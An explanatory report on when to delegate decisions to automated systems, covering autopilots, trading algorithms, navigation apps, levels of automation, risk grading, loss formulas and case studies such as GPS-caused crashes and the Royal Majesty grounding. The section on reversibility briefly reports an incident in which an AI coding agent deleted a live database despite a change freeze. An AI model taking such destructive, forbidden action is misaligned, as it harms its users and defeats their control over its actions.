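# Automation in navigation, trading and autopilots, and how governing decisions differ

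## What autopilots, trading algorithms and navigation apps decide

Automation means that a device or system does a job by itself that a person used to do. This is close to the definition in *Automation* (2003), part of a design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration. Autopilots steer aircraft, trading algorithms place orders in financial markets, and navigation apps choose routes for drivers. All three are now ordinary and most people accept them, but few would let a machine decide how to govern a country.

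Handing over a decision in this way is delegation, which means that a system gets the authority to decide within set limits while a person or organization stays answerable for the result. They stay answerable even when someone else supplied the system. Under EU rules, an investment firm that trades with another company's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the law, according to guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority, *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026).

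Most single decisions made by these systems are small and easy to undo. A pilot can turn back from a wrong heading, and a trader can sell what a program bought by mistake, usually at a modest loss. This doesn't fully explain why people accept the systems, because some failures are large and permanent. Nobody can reverse a crash, and a faulty program repeats its error whenever the same conditions come up, which can affect thousands of orders. Errors that make many automated decisions wrong at the same time are common, and regulators have good reason to worry about them. ESMA reviewed firms' controls after a 2022 flash crash (a sudden plunge in prices) in the Nordic countries, and warns that erroneous orders threaten the stability of markets as well as the firm that sent them.

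### What each system does

An autopilot holds or follows a path that the crew has selected. The chapter *Automated Flight Control* in the FAA's *Advanced Avionics Handbook* (2009), written for pilots of smaller aircraft, describes how an autopilot turns to a selected heading. To fly due west, for example, the pilot selects 270° with a knob and switches on the heading mode. The flight director, the computing part of the system, reads the current heading and bank angle, works out which way to turn and how far, and picks an angle of bank, usually 30° or less. Electromechanical devices called servos then move the control surfaces. The same equipment can hold an altitude, climb at a set rate, or fly a series of waypoints that the pilot has programmed.

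In heading mode, an autopilot ignores any route the pilot has programmed and keeps to the selected heading, sensible or not, until the fuel runs out. If the pilot sets a climb steeper than the engine can sustain, the autopilot will fly the aircraft into a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The FAA therefore tells pilots to check which mode is on, check that the aircraft is following the intended path, and be ready to take over by hand. It also tells them not to "help" an autopilot that is switched on. The autopilot can wrongly correct for the extra pressure on the controls, adjusting against it as far as it will go, and more than a few such events have ended in a crash.

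Trading algorithms vary more. The simplest to understand is the execution algorithm, which carries out a purchase or sale that somebody has already decided on. *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020), a study by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, gives the example of an order for $100 million of currency. Placing it all at once may push the price against the buyer, so the algorithm splits it into, say, 100 orders of $1 million and sends them out over time. Early versions sent equal slices at regular intervals. Later ones adjust to market conditions and spread the slices across many trading venues. In 2020 the BIS estimated that execution algorithms handled 10–20% of worldwide spot currency trading (trading for immediate delivery), or $200–400 billion a day.

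The user still has to choose the algorithm and its settings, because no schedule is best in every respect. Trading slowly disturbs the price less but exposes the user to market movements for longer. Waiting for a good price risks never completing the order. The BIS calls this trade-off the "execution trilemma".

Market-making algorithms quote prices at which a dealer will buy and sell, and typically try to bring the dealer's overall holding back to about zero. Hedge funds and trading firms also run programs that look for profitable trades. People give these programs much looser instructions, closer to "make money within these limits", and the program may determine whether to trade at all. The legal definition covers the whole range. In the handbook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, *algorithmic trading* means trading in which a computer automatically determines things such as whether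 to start an order, or its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. The definition excludes programs that only pass orders along to a trading venue. ESMA says professional trading without any algorithm is now an exception.

A navigation app computes a route and recomputes it when the driver departs from it. The software treats the road network as a graph, in which junctions are points and roads are the lines joining them. It assigns each road a number and searches for the path with the lowest total. *Traffic-Aware Navigation in Road Networks* (2026) explains that the lowest total typically means the fastest route, so each road's number depends on its length, speed limit and traffic.

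Traffic is the hard part of choosing a route because the app must predict the state of each road when the driver gets there. *Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020) describes how Google combines live location data from people using the app with records of past traffic. One California freeway typically moves at 65 miles per hour early in the morning and 15–20 in the late afternoon, so ten miles of it would take about 9 minutes in the morning and 30 to 40 in the afternoon. A side road that takes 20 minutes would therefore be faster than the freeway only in the afternoon. Google also weighs road surfaces, closures and drivers' reports of incidents, and reroutes a driver when it predicts a jam ahead. If the driver ignores the directions, the app plans a new route from the car's current position. Mapbox's *Route updates and rerouting*, a guide for developers who build such apps, describes this as the default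 when the software detects that the device has left the route.

A person sets the goal for an autopilot, trading algorithm or navigation app, and the system chooses how to meet it. How much the system has to work out depends on the goal. An autopilot given a heading has little to work out, while a trading program given a profit target has a great deal. The user doesn't always set the whole goal. A driver enters a destination, but a designer has already decided that the app should favor the fastest route and count unpaved roads as a disadvantage.

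### Levels of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the standard way to describe how much of a job a machine has taken over. It divides a job into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A machine can take over each function to a different degree.

*Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019), a review of older research, reprints a ten-level scale for how a person and a computer share the choice of action. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it suggests the full set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single option. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. From level 7 up, the computer acts without waiting for approval or a veto, and the levels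 differ mainly in what the person is told. At level 7 the computer always reports what it has done, at level 8 only on request, and at level 9 only if its program selects the matter for reporting. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person altogether.

Placing real systems on the scale takes some judgement, but the three come out roughly like this:

| Function | Autopilot turning to a set heading | Algorithm executing a large order | Navigation app |
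|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Reads heading, airspeed and altitude | Reads prices and orders across venues | Collects location data and incident reports |
| Analysing | Works out the size and direction of the turn | Assesses market conditions | Predicts traffic along the way |
| Choosing | Picks the bank angle (about level 7) | Picks the time and size of each slice (level 7 or higher; level 5 if a trader must approve) | Suggests one route or a few (level 3 or 4) |
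| Acting | Servos move the control surfaces | Sends the orders | The driver steers |

The navigation app gathers and analyses nearly all of the information but does none of the driving, whereas the autopilot and the execution algorithm also act on their analysis.

Levels of automation apply to individual decisions, so it makes little sense to assign one to a whole aircraft. When a pilot selects a heading of 270°, the pilot makes that choice without help from the autopilot (level 1), but the autopilot then sets the bank angle. Gawron also records a much cruder scale that some aircraft operators use, with three steps: flying by hand, using the autopilot for short periods, and leaving it coupled to the flight management computer for hours.

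The 2000 model has shaped decades of experiments, but it has critics. As *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) recounts, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejected the assumption that more automation must mean less human control, and argued for systems with plenty of both. The navigation app supports that view, since it automates the whole calculation and leaves the driver free to ignore the answer. An autopilot fits less neatly because, although the pilot can switch it off, that control helps only if the pilot notices a problem in time.

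### In the loop and on the loop

A system with a "human in the loop" needs a person to approve each decision before it takes effect, while a system with a "human on the loop" acts by itself as a person watches and can step in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase "human in the loop" partly to aviation, where the person is there to prevent harm, and partly to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises the serious actions.

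Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that levels 5 and 6 of the ten-step scale differ in kind, not just in degree, although the scale doesn't mark this. At level 5 nothing happens unless the person acts, whereas at level 6 the decision goes through unless the person intervenes. This matters most when the person is distracted, asleep or overwhelmed, because a level 5 system then takes no action while a level 6 system carries on.

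By this test, a driver with a navigation app is in the loop, because the car does not turn until the driver turns the wheel. A pilot with the autopilot on is on the loop. Traders can be in either position. Some firms require a trader to authorise orders before they go out, and some of them might argue that this puts them outside the rules on algorithmic trading. ESMA disagrees, because the computer still determined the terms of the order.

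One machine can also put the same person in several positions. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for rerouting. The emergency braking is too fast for anyone to correct, so people can control it only by adjusting the brakes' sensitivity in advance. Fast trading programs raise the same difficulty. People control them largely through preset limits and a kill switch, which stops an automatic system at once and, in trading, cancels its open orders.

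None of this guarantees that the person is paying attention. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it, or to miss what the machine fails to report. A driver might turn into a closed road because the app showed it as open, or miss a closure sign because the app gave no warning. The FAA lists "blindly following" the flight director's cues among pilots' common errors. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related problem, anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with a machine's decision if they see it before forming their own. The term "human in the loop" refers to a person's position, however well they fill it. A person who approves everything still qualifies, since Baum and Laux count even a routine sign-off as a gate.

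### Terms for judging a decision

Five properties of a decision bear on whether to delegate it.

Reversibility is how fully someone can undo the effects of a wrong decision, and how much time, money and effort that takes. Buying a coat from a shop that gives refunds is highly reversible, though returning it takes a second trip.

Stakes are the size of the harm if a wrong decision stands. Choosing a bad film wastes only an evening, so the stakes are low. Stakes differ from reversibility because a mistake can be impossible to undo and still do little harm, as when someone burns a dinner.

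A system's scope is the range of situations in which it may decide, the actions it may choose, and the number of people or transactions it affects. A thermostat in one flat can only turn one household's heating on and off. If the same thermostat controlled the heating for a tower block, its scope would be larger, though each decision would be just as simple. A fault common to every decision is more dangerous when the scope is larger. If an algorithm buys $1 million of currency at a price 0.1% too high, the mistake costs $1,000, but if the same fault affects all 100 slices of a $100 million order, it costs $100,000.

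Checkability is how soon and how surely someone can tell that a decision was wrong. The wrong key fails in the lock straight away, but a poor choice of pension fund may take decades to show, and even then the poor returns might be due to bad luck.

Contestability is the ability of a person affected by a decision to challenge it and have it changed, as a motorist can with a parking fine.

Besides producing a good or bad result, some decisions settle or express who a group is, what it values or who holds authority in it. This report calls them high-identity decisions, which is not an established term. For example, when the members of a football club vote on whether to change its colours, they are deciding something about the club itself. Many would object if a program picked the colours, even if they liked the result.

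## How to grade a decision before delegating it

Anyone considering delegating a decision to a machine can ask about the properties above in this order: reversibility, stakes, scope, checkability, the time available for human review, and exposure to manipulation. No standard prescribes this order. Reversibility comes first because it limits how much damage a mistake can do. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a framework for deciding how much freedom to give AI in software security, also ranks it first, on the grounds that an error that can be undone is only a setback. Contestability has no separate question because an appeal helps mainly by exposing an error and getting someone to undo it.

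Two invented cases show how the questions work. In one, a navigation app sends a driver down a slow route. In the other, a welfare office's program stops a benefit that the claimant should still receive.

### The six questions

Reversibility is usually a matter of degree. The driver can turn round but won't get the lost ten minutes back. The office can restart the payments and send the arrears, but it can't reverse an eviction that happened in the meantime. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how people and AI agents should hand tasks to each other, counts a financial trade as irreversible, along with deleting a database and sending an email outside the organization. This seems too strict for trades, since a trader can usually sell again at a modest loss.

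Reversibility also depends on what people have prepared. Ghanem recounts a 2025 incident in which an AI coding agent deleted a live database even though its users had declared a freeze on changes. A stored copy of the data helped undo the damage. Backups make a deletion reversible, and a cooling-off period can do the same for a payment.

When grading a decision's stakes, it matters who bears the harm. A driver sent on a slow route loses time worth a few dollars. A claimant whose benefit is stopped loses the money and may be unable to pay the rent, while the office may even save money. An office that counts only its own losses will therefore badly underestimate the stakes.

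The person delegating can usually shrink a system's scope. A program that may hold a payment for a week and must then pass the case to an official has a smaller scope than one that may end the claim. Ghanem calls such limits an "action envelope", and gives the example of an automatically expiring block on a suspicious internet address.

How easily a decision can be checked depends partly on who is checking it. A driver whose navigation app picks a bad route sees the traffic jam. A benefits claimant notices the missing money but may not know whether the decision was wrong, and the office won't find out unless somebody complains. It also matters whether the check is independent of the machine, because a second program that relies on the same faulty income records will approve the same wrong decision.

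For time, the grader compares how long the decision can wait with how long a competent person needs to review it. If it can't wait that long, as with emergency braking, nobody can approve each case, and the choice is between letting the machine act within preset limits and not automating at all. A benefits office can nearly always wait a few days before stopping a payment, so a person has time to review the decision.

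A decision is exposed to manipulation when somebody who gains from a wrong decision can influence it. A resident who wants a quieter street might report an accident that never happened. An error rate measured in ordinary use is then a poor guide to later errors, because people who find a trick that works will repeat it. Ghanem also asks whether the decision changes the machine itself, for example by retraining it on new data, because an attacker could tamper with that data and corrupt many later decisions.

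One very bad answer can be enough to rule out delegation, so averaging the answers would be a mistake. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), a protocol from the AI lab of the bank Santander, therefore tests each risk separately. A job must first offer a net benefit of at least 15%, then score below 0.70, on a scale from 0 to 1, on each of four risks in turn: lost know-how, reduced ability to cope with failures, regulation, and damage to trust. In one made-up example, the coaching of managers passes on the other risks but scores 0.83 on trust, so the AI may only assist a human coach. A job that passes every test must also have a weighted average below 0.60, which excludes jobs that come close to failing on everything.

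Choosing a route scores well on almost all six questions. Stopping a benefit scores badly on stakes and checkability and is only partly reversible, but there is plenty of time to decide. This suggests that the program should recommend when to stop a benefit and an official should approve each recommendation before it takes effect, which is level 5 on the ten-step scale. Canada's government already sorts automated decisions in a similar way, into impact levels that depend partly on how reversible and lasting the effects are.

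### How two published lists compare

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task and don't rank them. Ghanem lists five and calls reversibility the most important.

| Question | Tomašev and colleagues | Ghanem |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Reversibility | Reversibility, ranked first |
| Stakes | Criticality | Consequence |
| Scope | Constraints, in part | Not a criterion; people set it through the action envelope |
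| Checkability | Verifiability: how hard and costly it is to check the result | Verifiability: whether an independent check exists |
| Time for review | Not listed; "duration" means how long the task takes | Time-criticality |
| Exposure to manipulation | Not listed; covered under security | Adversarial exposure |
| No matching question | Complexity, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, contextuality, subjectivity | None |

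Both lists include reversibility, stakes and checkability. Most of the extra items from Tomašev and colleagues help with choosing who should do a task and at what price, rather than whether to delegate it. An exception is subjectivity, which measures how much success depends on preference, as with a logo. It will matter a great deal for decisions about how to govern. Neither list includes the number of people a system reaches, although both works discuss faults that spread across many decisions.

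Ghanem also turns the five criteria into a rule. A machine may act alone only if the action is easy to undo, minor, open to an independent check and hard to manipulate. Sorting security alerts qualifies. When there is no time for review, the machine may act within preset limits if the action is reversible *or* checkable. Read literally, this would allow a machine to take a grave and irreversible action when there was no time for review, as long as an independent check existed. Elsewhere Ghanem writes that actions within the limits must be reversible, which is surely the better rule.

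Nobody seems to have tested whether either list predicts which delegations go well. Tomašev and colleagues offer a proposal, and Ghanem reports no new experiment and covers only software security. The nearest thing to a test is a small study, *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), in which 20 computer science students did five everyday tasks with an AI agent and rated it after each one. The students trusted the agent least when it emailed a professor (3.10 out of 5), and they also most wanted it to ask before acting on that task (4.65). They didn't react the same way when it had to identify the right file to submit for a grade, although the stakes were higher.

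That is weak support for putting reversibility ahead of stakes. The agent sent the email but only gave advice about the file, so the students may have been reacting to the agent acting rather than advising. The ratings also measure what the students wanted, not whether asking first would have prevented any errors.

### A simple model of the loss

Grades don't show how much worse one decision is than another. A rough formula can:

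Expected loss per decision = p × [H × (1 − d × r) + d × u]

Here p is the chance that the decision is wrong, and H is the harm, in dollars, if a wrong decision stands. The chance that somebody notices the error in time is d, the share of the harm they can then undo is r, and the cost of undoing it is u. Averaged over wrong decisions, corrections remove a share d × r of the harm, leaving 1 − d × r, and cost d × u.

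The numbers below are made up, but the comparison is useful.

| | Wrong route | Wrongly stopped benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error (p) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Harm if it stands (H) | $5 | $5,000 |
| Chance of noticing in time (d) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Share of harm undone (r) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cost of undoing (u) | $0.50 | $200 |
| Average cost of one error | $1.85 | $4,310 |
| Expected loss per decision | about $0.04 | about $86 |

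The program is wrong equally often in both cases, but the expected loss is about 2,300 times larger for the benefit. Higher stakes account for a factor of 1,000, and worse detection and repair for only about 2.3, which counts against the view that reversibility matters most.

Reversibility also reduces losses only when errors are detected, because the formula multiplies r by d. If the office makes stopped benefits much easier to restore, raising r from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected loss falls only from $86 to $74, because the office still misses most of its errors. If it raises d to 0.9 instead, the loss falls to $59. If it does both, the loss falls to $23. Asking only the first question, about reversibility, is therefore not enough, since a generous refund policy achieves very little if the office has no way of finding its mistakes.

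*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the chance of detecting an error as dependent on how much effort a worker puts into checking. Suppose a $10 review of each benefit decision raises d from 0.3 to 0.8. If the reviewer looks after the payments have stopped, the expected loss falls to $63, so the $10 review saves $23. If the reviewer looks before they stop, catching an error prevents all of the harm (r = 1), and the loss falls to $23, a saving of $63. The reviewer is equally accurate in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from timing. For the route, even a perfect review can't pay for itself if it costs more than four cents.

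*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) gives a similar formula. It multiplies the chance of a failure by the chance that the failure causes harm at a given level of automation, and by the average severity of that harm. If undoing an error is free and complete, the two formulas agree, and the chance of a failure causing harm is 1 − d. The paper rightly emphasizes that organizations concentrate on making the machine more accurate when they could also cut losses with faster detection, easier overrides and kill switches.

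Srivastava and Sah haven't estimated their formula from data. They illustrate it with Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. They work backwards from that loss to a 98% chance of failure, but a single event isn't enough to support that figure.

The simple model has three weaknesses. It assumes that whoever notices an error always undoes it, which is sensible only if the harm undone (H × r) exceeds the cost u. It treats p as fixed, although manipulation can raise it. It also lets a tiny chance of error cancel out an enormous harm, which few people would accept for a harm such as a plane crash. For harms of that size, a separate pass-or-fail test is safer than an average.

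### When one fault affects every decision

An expected loss also doesn't show how errors cluster. Suppose a system makes a million decisions, each with a 0.02 chance of being wrong. The expected number of errors is 20,000. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically differs from the average, is √(1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 140, so the total will almost always be within a few hundred of 20,000.

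Now suppose that all the decisions depend on one piece of code, so a fault in it makes either all of them fail or none. There is a 98% chance of no errors and a 2% chance of a million errors. The expected number of errors is still 20,000, but the standard deviation is now 140,000.

The expected loss from the stopped benefits would be about $86 million whether the errors were independent or came from a common fault. If they were independent, the office could budget roughly that amount. With a common fault, it would have a 1 in 50 chance of losing $4.3 billion and would otherwise lose nothing, so a trial run would probably show no errors.

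Real systems fall somewhere in between, but a correlation of only 0.01 between any two errors raises the standard deviation to about 14,000, a hundred times the figure for independent errors.

The other numbers in the model would change too. People would notice a million stopped benefits much sooner than a few scattered ones, so d would rise. But the office couldn't restore a million payments in a week, so r would probably fall. Whether the loss per error rises or falls depends on which effect is stronger, and an office can influence that by planning in advance how to stop the program and pay everyone in the meantime.

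Checks can also fail when the checker shares the faults of the program it checks. Suppose a program is wrong 2% of the time and a second program, which checks it, misses 10% of errors. If these failures are independent, 0.2% of decisions are wrong and get through. But if both programs learned from the same data, the checker may miss, say, 40% of the first program's errors, and 0.8% get through. In the formula, d drops from 0.9 to 0.6. Ghanem proposes measuring this effect directly, by dividing the rate at which a checker misses the machine's own errors by the rate at which it misses independently planted ones. The ratio in this example is 4, and it would be 1 if the failures were independent.

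There is decent evidence of this problem, at least in software. Ghanem cites a well-known experiment in which 27 programs, written separately to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. In a 2026 study of AI-written programs, a majority vote among five programs gave less than half the improvement expected if their errors had been independent. Using models from different suppliers doesn't guarantee different mistakes, since the models may share much of their training data.

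Because of anchoring, a human reviewer isn't automatically independent either, so Ghanem wants reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Whether to commit to the machine now or find out more first is a separate question from how bad a wrong decision would be. Economists have studied this question with land in mind. Quasi-option value is the value of what people learn by putting off an irreversible decision. The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and to work by the economist Claude Henry in the same year.

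The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to weighing environmental costs and benefits, explains the value of waiting with the example of a forest that a government could clear for farming. Nobody yet knows how much the forest is worth. If the government waits and the forest turns out to be valuable, keeping it brings a total benefit of 320, while clearing it then brings 140. If the forest turns out to be worth little, keeping it brings 60 and clearing it still brings 140. By waiting, the government can pick the better option in either case, which it can't do if it has already cleared the forest.

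The same reasoning applies to adopting an automatic system. Suppose that adoption is irrevocable, and that it gains $10 million with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise loses $20 million. The expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or $1 million, so adopting the system is slightly better than not adopting it. Now suppose that the organization can first run a $1 million trial that shows for certain whether the system works. It keeps the system if it works and drops it without further loss if it doesn't, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 1, or $6 million. Keeping the choice open adds $5 million to the expected value, even after the cost of the trial.

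*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives the general form of the value of learning before deciding, as the average result of choosing the best option after learning minus the result of choosing the option that looks best on average beforehand. In the example, that is 7 − 1, or $6 million before the cost of the trial. This value can never be negative. It also doesn't depend on disliking risk, so an organization that cares only about averages should still want the trial.

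Fisher points out that learning and the freedom to act on it are both essential. A trial that reveals nothing would be worth 1 − 1, or zero, which is worse than adopting the system immediately. A trial that exposed a bad system only half the time would be worth $3 million. This seriously limits the value of trials for decisions that are hard to check. A six-month trial produces thousands of clear results for a route planner but might produce none for a program that sets pension policy.

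Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where delay avoids unrecoverable spending but lets the warming continue. An office that spends two years testing a faster way to handle claims leaves people waiting under the old system, and some of them won't recover what they lose. The arithmetic above leaves out this harm, so it slightly overstates the value of the trial.

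### Undoing a decision and withdrawing the delegation

The trial was worth $6 million only because the organization could end it without further loss. If ending it costs $10 million, the trial's value falls to 6 − 0.3 × 10, or $3 million. If ending it costs more than about $16.7 million, the trial is worth less than adopting the system irrevocably.

Withdrawing the delegation is different from reversing a single decision, which the first question covers. An organization may find it easy to correct one case but very hard to take the whole job back from the machine. Withdrawal also tends to get harder over time, because staff leave and those who stay forget how to do the work.

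Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied a Finnish company whose accountants had used a program for more than a decade to calculate how fixed assets lose value and fill in the tax forms. The program was reliable, and the accountants stopped thinking about what it did. In 2015 the company replaced it with a general accounting system that left much of this work to people.

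The accountants couldn't list every feature the new system needed because they didn't know everything the old one had been doing. Somebody dismissed one function as a "luxury feature". It allocated differences in depreciation, and the company took a year or more to notice that nobody was doing this. The accountants recovered by studying the regulations, taking courses, copying the old program's forms into spreadsheets, and paying the old supplier for advice.

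One accountant had never done the work by hand, so she had no skill to lose. That may become the more common problem as new staff replace people who remember the manual process. The evidence is thin, though. The researchers interviewed 16 people, all at one company, and only three had worked with both systems. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a later case study of automation in accounting, describes the same process as a loop in which reliance leads to complacency and complacency to lost skill. It adds that workers and managers may not notice this happening.

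Rodríguez Arias and colleagues try to show the build-up with a measure called automation debt. It is based on the share of a process that is automated, with each step weighted by the time it takes. In their example, a bank splits a loan application into five steps of equal length and finds that each is safe to automate. If it automates all five, the share is 1.00 and nobody runs any part of the process. A share of 0.80 or above triggers a warning, unless the law requires a person at one of the remaining steps. If the law requires a person to supervise the underwriting (the decision on whether to lend) and the bank automates the other four steps, the share is 0.80 but there is no warning.

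This can reveal that five sensible delegations add up to a process nobody can take back, which grading one decision at a time would miss. The researchers also calculate the share for each part of a process, so the Finnish company's fixed-asset work would probably have set off the warning even if its accounting as a whole had not.

The legal exception is harder to defend. A legally required signature cancels the warning even if the signer could no longer do the job, but a skilled person the bank keeps by choice doesn't cancel it. The 0.80 figure, like the protocol's other numbers, comes from discussion inside the bank's lab. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues are checking the protocol against past decisions but have no results yet.

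The proposed remedies are mostly ways of staying in practice. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some tasks that the machine could do, just to maintain their skills. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI agents, recommends keeping a written register of everything the team has delegated and treating it as routine to take a task back, so that nobody has to admit failure to do it. It argues that organizations under pressure to produce more will keep delegating more unless taking tasks back is easy. All of these measures take effort. A useful addition to the grading would be to ask who could do the job next Monday if the machine stopped, and to ask again every year.

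### Who decides what counts as harm

Somebody has to supply a figure for H. In the benefit case it was $5,000, which gave an expected loss of $86 per decision. An office that counts only its own trouble might put H at $500, which gives about $10, while a campaigner who has seen families lose their homes might say $50,000, which gives about $850. This disagreement changes the result much more than tripling the chance of noticing errors and nearly doubling the share undone, which together lowered it from $86 to $23.

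Similarly, the OECD describes a study of Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified conserving more forest, but mattered considerably less than ordinary arguments about what the forest was worth and to whom.

The single p also combines errors that people may weigh differently. A benefits program can wrongly stop a payment or wrongly continue one, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Suppose a new setting leads to 100 fewer wrongful stops and 300 more wrongful payments. This is an improvement only if a wrongful stop does more than three times as much harm as a wrongful payment. The program must have some setting, so whoever picks it has made a judgment about how the two harms compare, possibly while believing it was a technical adjustment.

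Ghanem gives this job to an "accountable owner", a named person who decides what counts as high or low and answers for the results. This works reasonably well inside a company, where the owner often bears the loss, but less well when a bank or a government department grades decisions about other people. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues admit that an institution could adjust their weights until the protocol approves whatever saves money, and they want a signed record of every change. Even a signed record wouldn't show that the people who chose the weights had any right to choose them for everybody else.

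A disagreement about H doesn't need settling if each side's figure leads to the same decision, which the grader can check by repeating the calculation with each one. For the wrong route, even a harm of $50 gives an expected loss of only 29 cents, so people who disagree about the value of a driver's time can still agree to use the app. For the benefit, figures of $10 and $850 could easily lead to opposite choices about whether an official should look at each case. Someone then needs the authority to set H, and the grading procedure can't determine who that should be. It is harder still to settle H when people disagree about the aim itself, so that one group wants what another counts as harm.

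## Navigation apps and the user who can ignore them

Navigation is closer to an ideal case for delegation than flying or trading. One person chooses the destination, can usually tell within minutes whether the directions are good, and can ignore them without asking anyone. Since the app replans after a missed turn, most mistakes delay the user by only a few minutes.

### Finding a route and recovering from a missed turn

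In 1959, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published the classic method for finding the fastest route. It works outwards from the start, each time handling the remaining junction that it can reach soonest. Commercial apps need faster variants because a real map has millions of junctions, but two are enough to show the idea.

Suppose home is 4 minutes from junction A and 7 from junction B. A is 2 minutes from B and 10 from the office, and B is 3 minutes from the office. The search checks A first because it is closer to home. Via A, the office is 14 minutes from home and B is 6, which is faster than the direct road to B. The search then checks B, which is 3 minutes from the office, and replaces the 14-minute total with 9 minutes. The best route is therefore home, A, B, office.

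If the driver misses the turn at A and continues for a minute along the slow road to the office, the app runs the same search from the car's new position. Carrying on would take another 9 minutes, while turning back would take 1 minute to A and 5 more to the office, so the app suggests turning back. The mistake adds 2 minutes to the trip. The app responds to live traffic in the same way. If a crash increases the time for the last stretch from 3 minutes to 12 while the driver is still approaching A, the route through B would take 14 minutes from A, so the app switches to the slow road, which would take 10.

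The quality of a route depends on the data the app searches. If the map doesn't record that a road is a dirt track or runs under a low bridge, the search treats it like any other road.

### When the driver follows a bad route

A driver decides whether to make each turn, which is about as much control as a user can have, yet people have still driven into swamps and onto railway tracks. For *Understanding "Death by GPS"* (2017), Lin, Kuehl and colleagues collected 158 English-language news reports of separate incidents since 2010, because none of the police forces and safety agencies they contacted had a suitable database. The incidents killed 52 people in total and included 90 crashes, 31 cases of people getting stuck or stranded, and 25 long detours.

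That number doesn't measure how often bad routes cause deaths, because newspapers are more likely to report deaths than detours, and nobody knows how many incidents went unreported or how many journeys ended safely. At least 21 of the roughly 45 fatal incidents also involved distraction. For example, one driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map, which would have been just as dangerous if the route had been perfect.

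Still, the crashes don't look like ordinary ones that occurred while an app was running. Vehicles hitting buildings, walls, guardrails or low bridges made up 42% of them, compared with less than 2% of crashes in a representative sample of US police reports. Journalists' preference for odd stories may explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it. Lin and colleagues identified a technical cause in 120 incidents. In 64 of these, the map lacked or misstated details about a road, most often its width, its surface or the height of a bridge. The map omitted or misplaced the road itself in only five cases.

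A driver can't easily catch this kind of error because the route looks normal until the car is on it. Among incidents where the reports showed whether the people involved were local, 78% involved people from outside the area. People use navigation apps more away from home, so the figure doesn't prove that visitors face a greater risk per journey, but they are less able to spot a bad route. The woman who drove into a swamp said that she didn't know the area and that "this was the road it told me to take."

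Rerouting doesn't help once a car is stuck. In rural Nevada, a Canadian couple chose their device's "shortest path" option, which led them onto a barely maintained road. They were stuck there for 49 days, and the husband died. In terms of the earlier loss formula, they probably noticed the error fairly soon, but by then they could undo very little of the harm.

The remedy depends on whether the driver could have seen the problem. In Herisau, Switzerland, drivers looking for a residential street keep getting stuck on a steep gravel hiking trail that is closed to vehicles. The Swiss National Science Foundation reports in *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos* that researchers it funds want drivers to take more responsibility. That makes sense when there is a sign at the entrance, but it helps much less when a driver can't know that the road will turn to mud 30 kilometres further on. Lin and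 colleagues consider general warnings to pay attention ineffective and would rather fix the data, by leaving roads out of the network until their surface and clearance are known and by accounting for the type of vehicle.

### The Royal Majesty

A wrong position is harder to notice than a wrong road, because everything on the screen can be consistent and still false. On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, with 1,509 people on board, ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the accident cost about $7 million in damage and lost revenue. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

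About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the cable from its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using only speed and heading. It chirped faintly for a second and showed the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a display about three inches high. According to the NTSB, nobody had programmed the autopilot to detect this change, so it kept steering as though the position was accurate and stopped correcting for wind and current. The ship drifted off course by about half a mile an hour, too slowly for anybody to feel, and the crew didn't notice for about 34 hours.

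The officers had several checks, but the main ones relied on the faulty receiver. The autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoned position and would have sounded a loud alarm if that position had differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations used the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed almost perfectly and the alarm did not sound. The officers also plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, as the captain required, but took the coordinates from the GPS.

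The officers could have checked the GPS against the ship's Loran-C receiver, which finds a position independently, from radio stations on land, and showed the correct position after the grounding. They treated it as a backup to use only if the GPS failed, so they would not have used it to discover a failure. Another alarm, for shallow water, could have warned them up to 40 minutes before the grounding, but somebody had left it at its harbour setting of zero.

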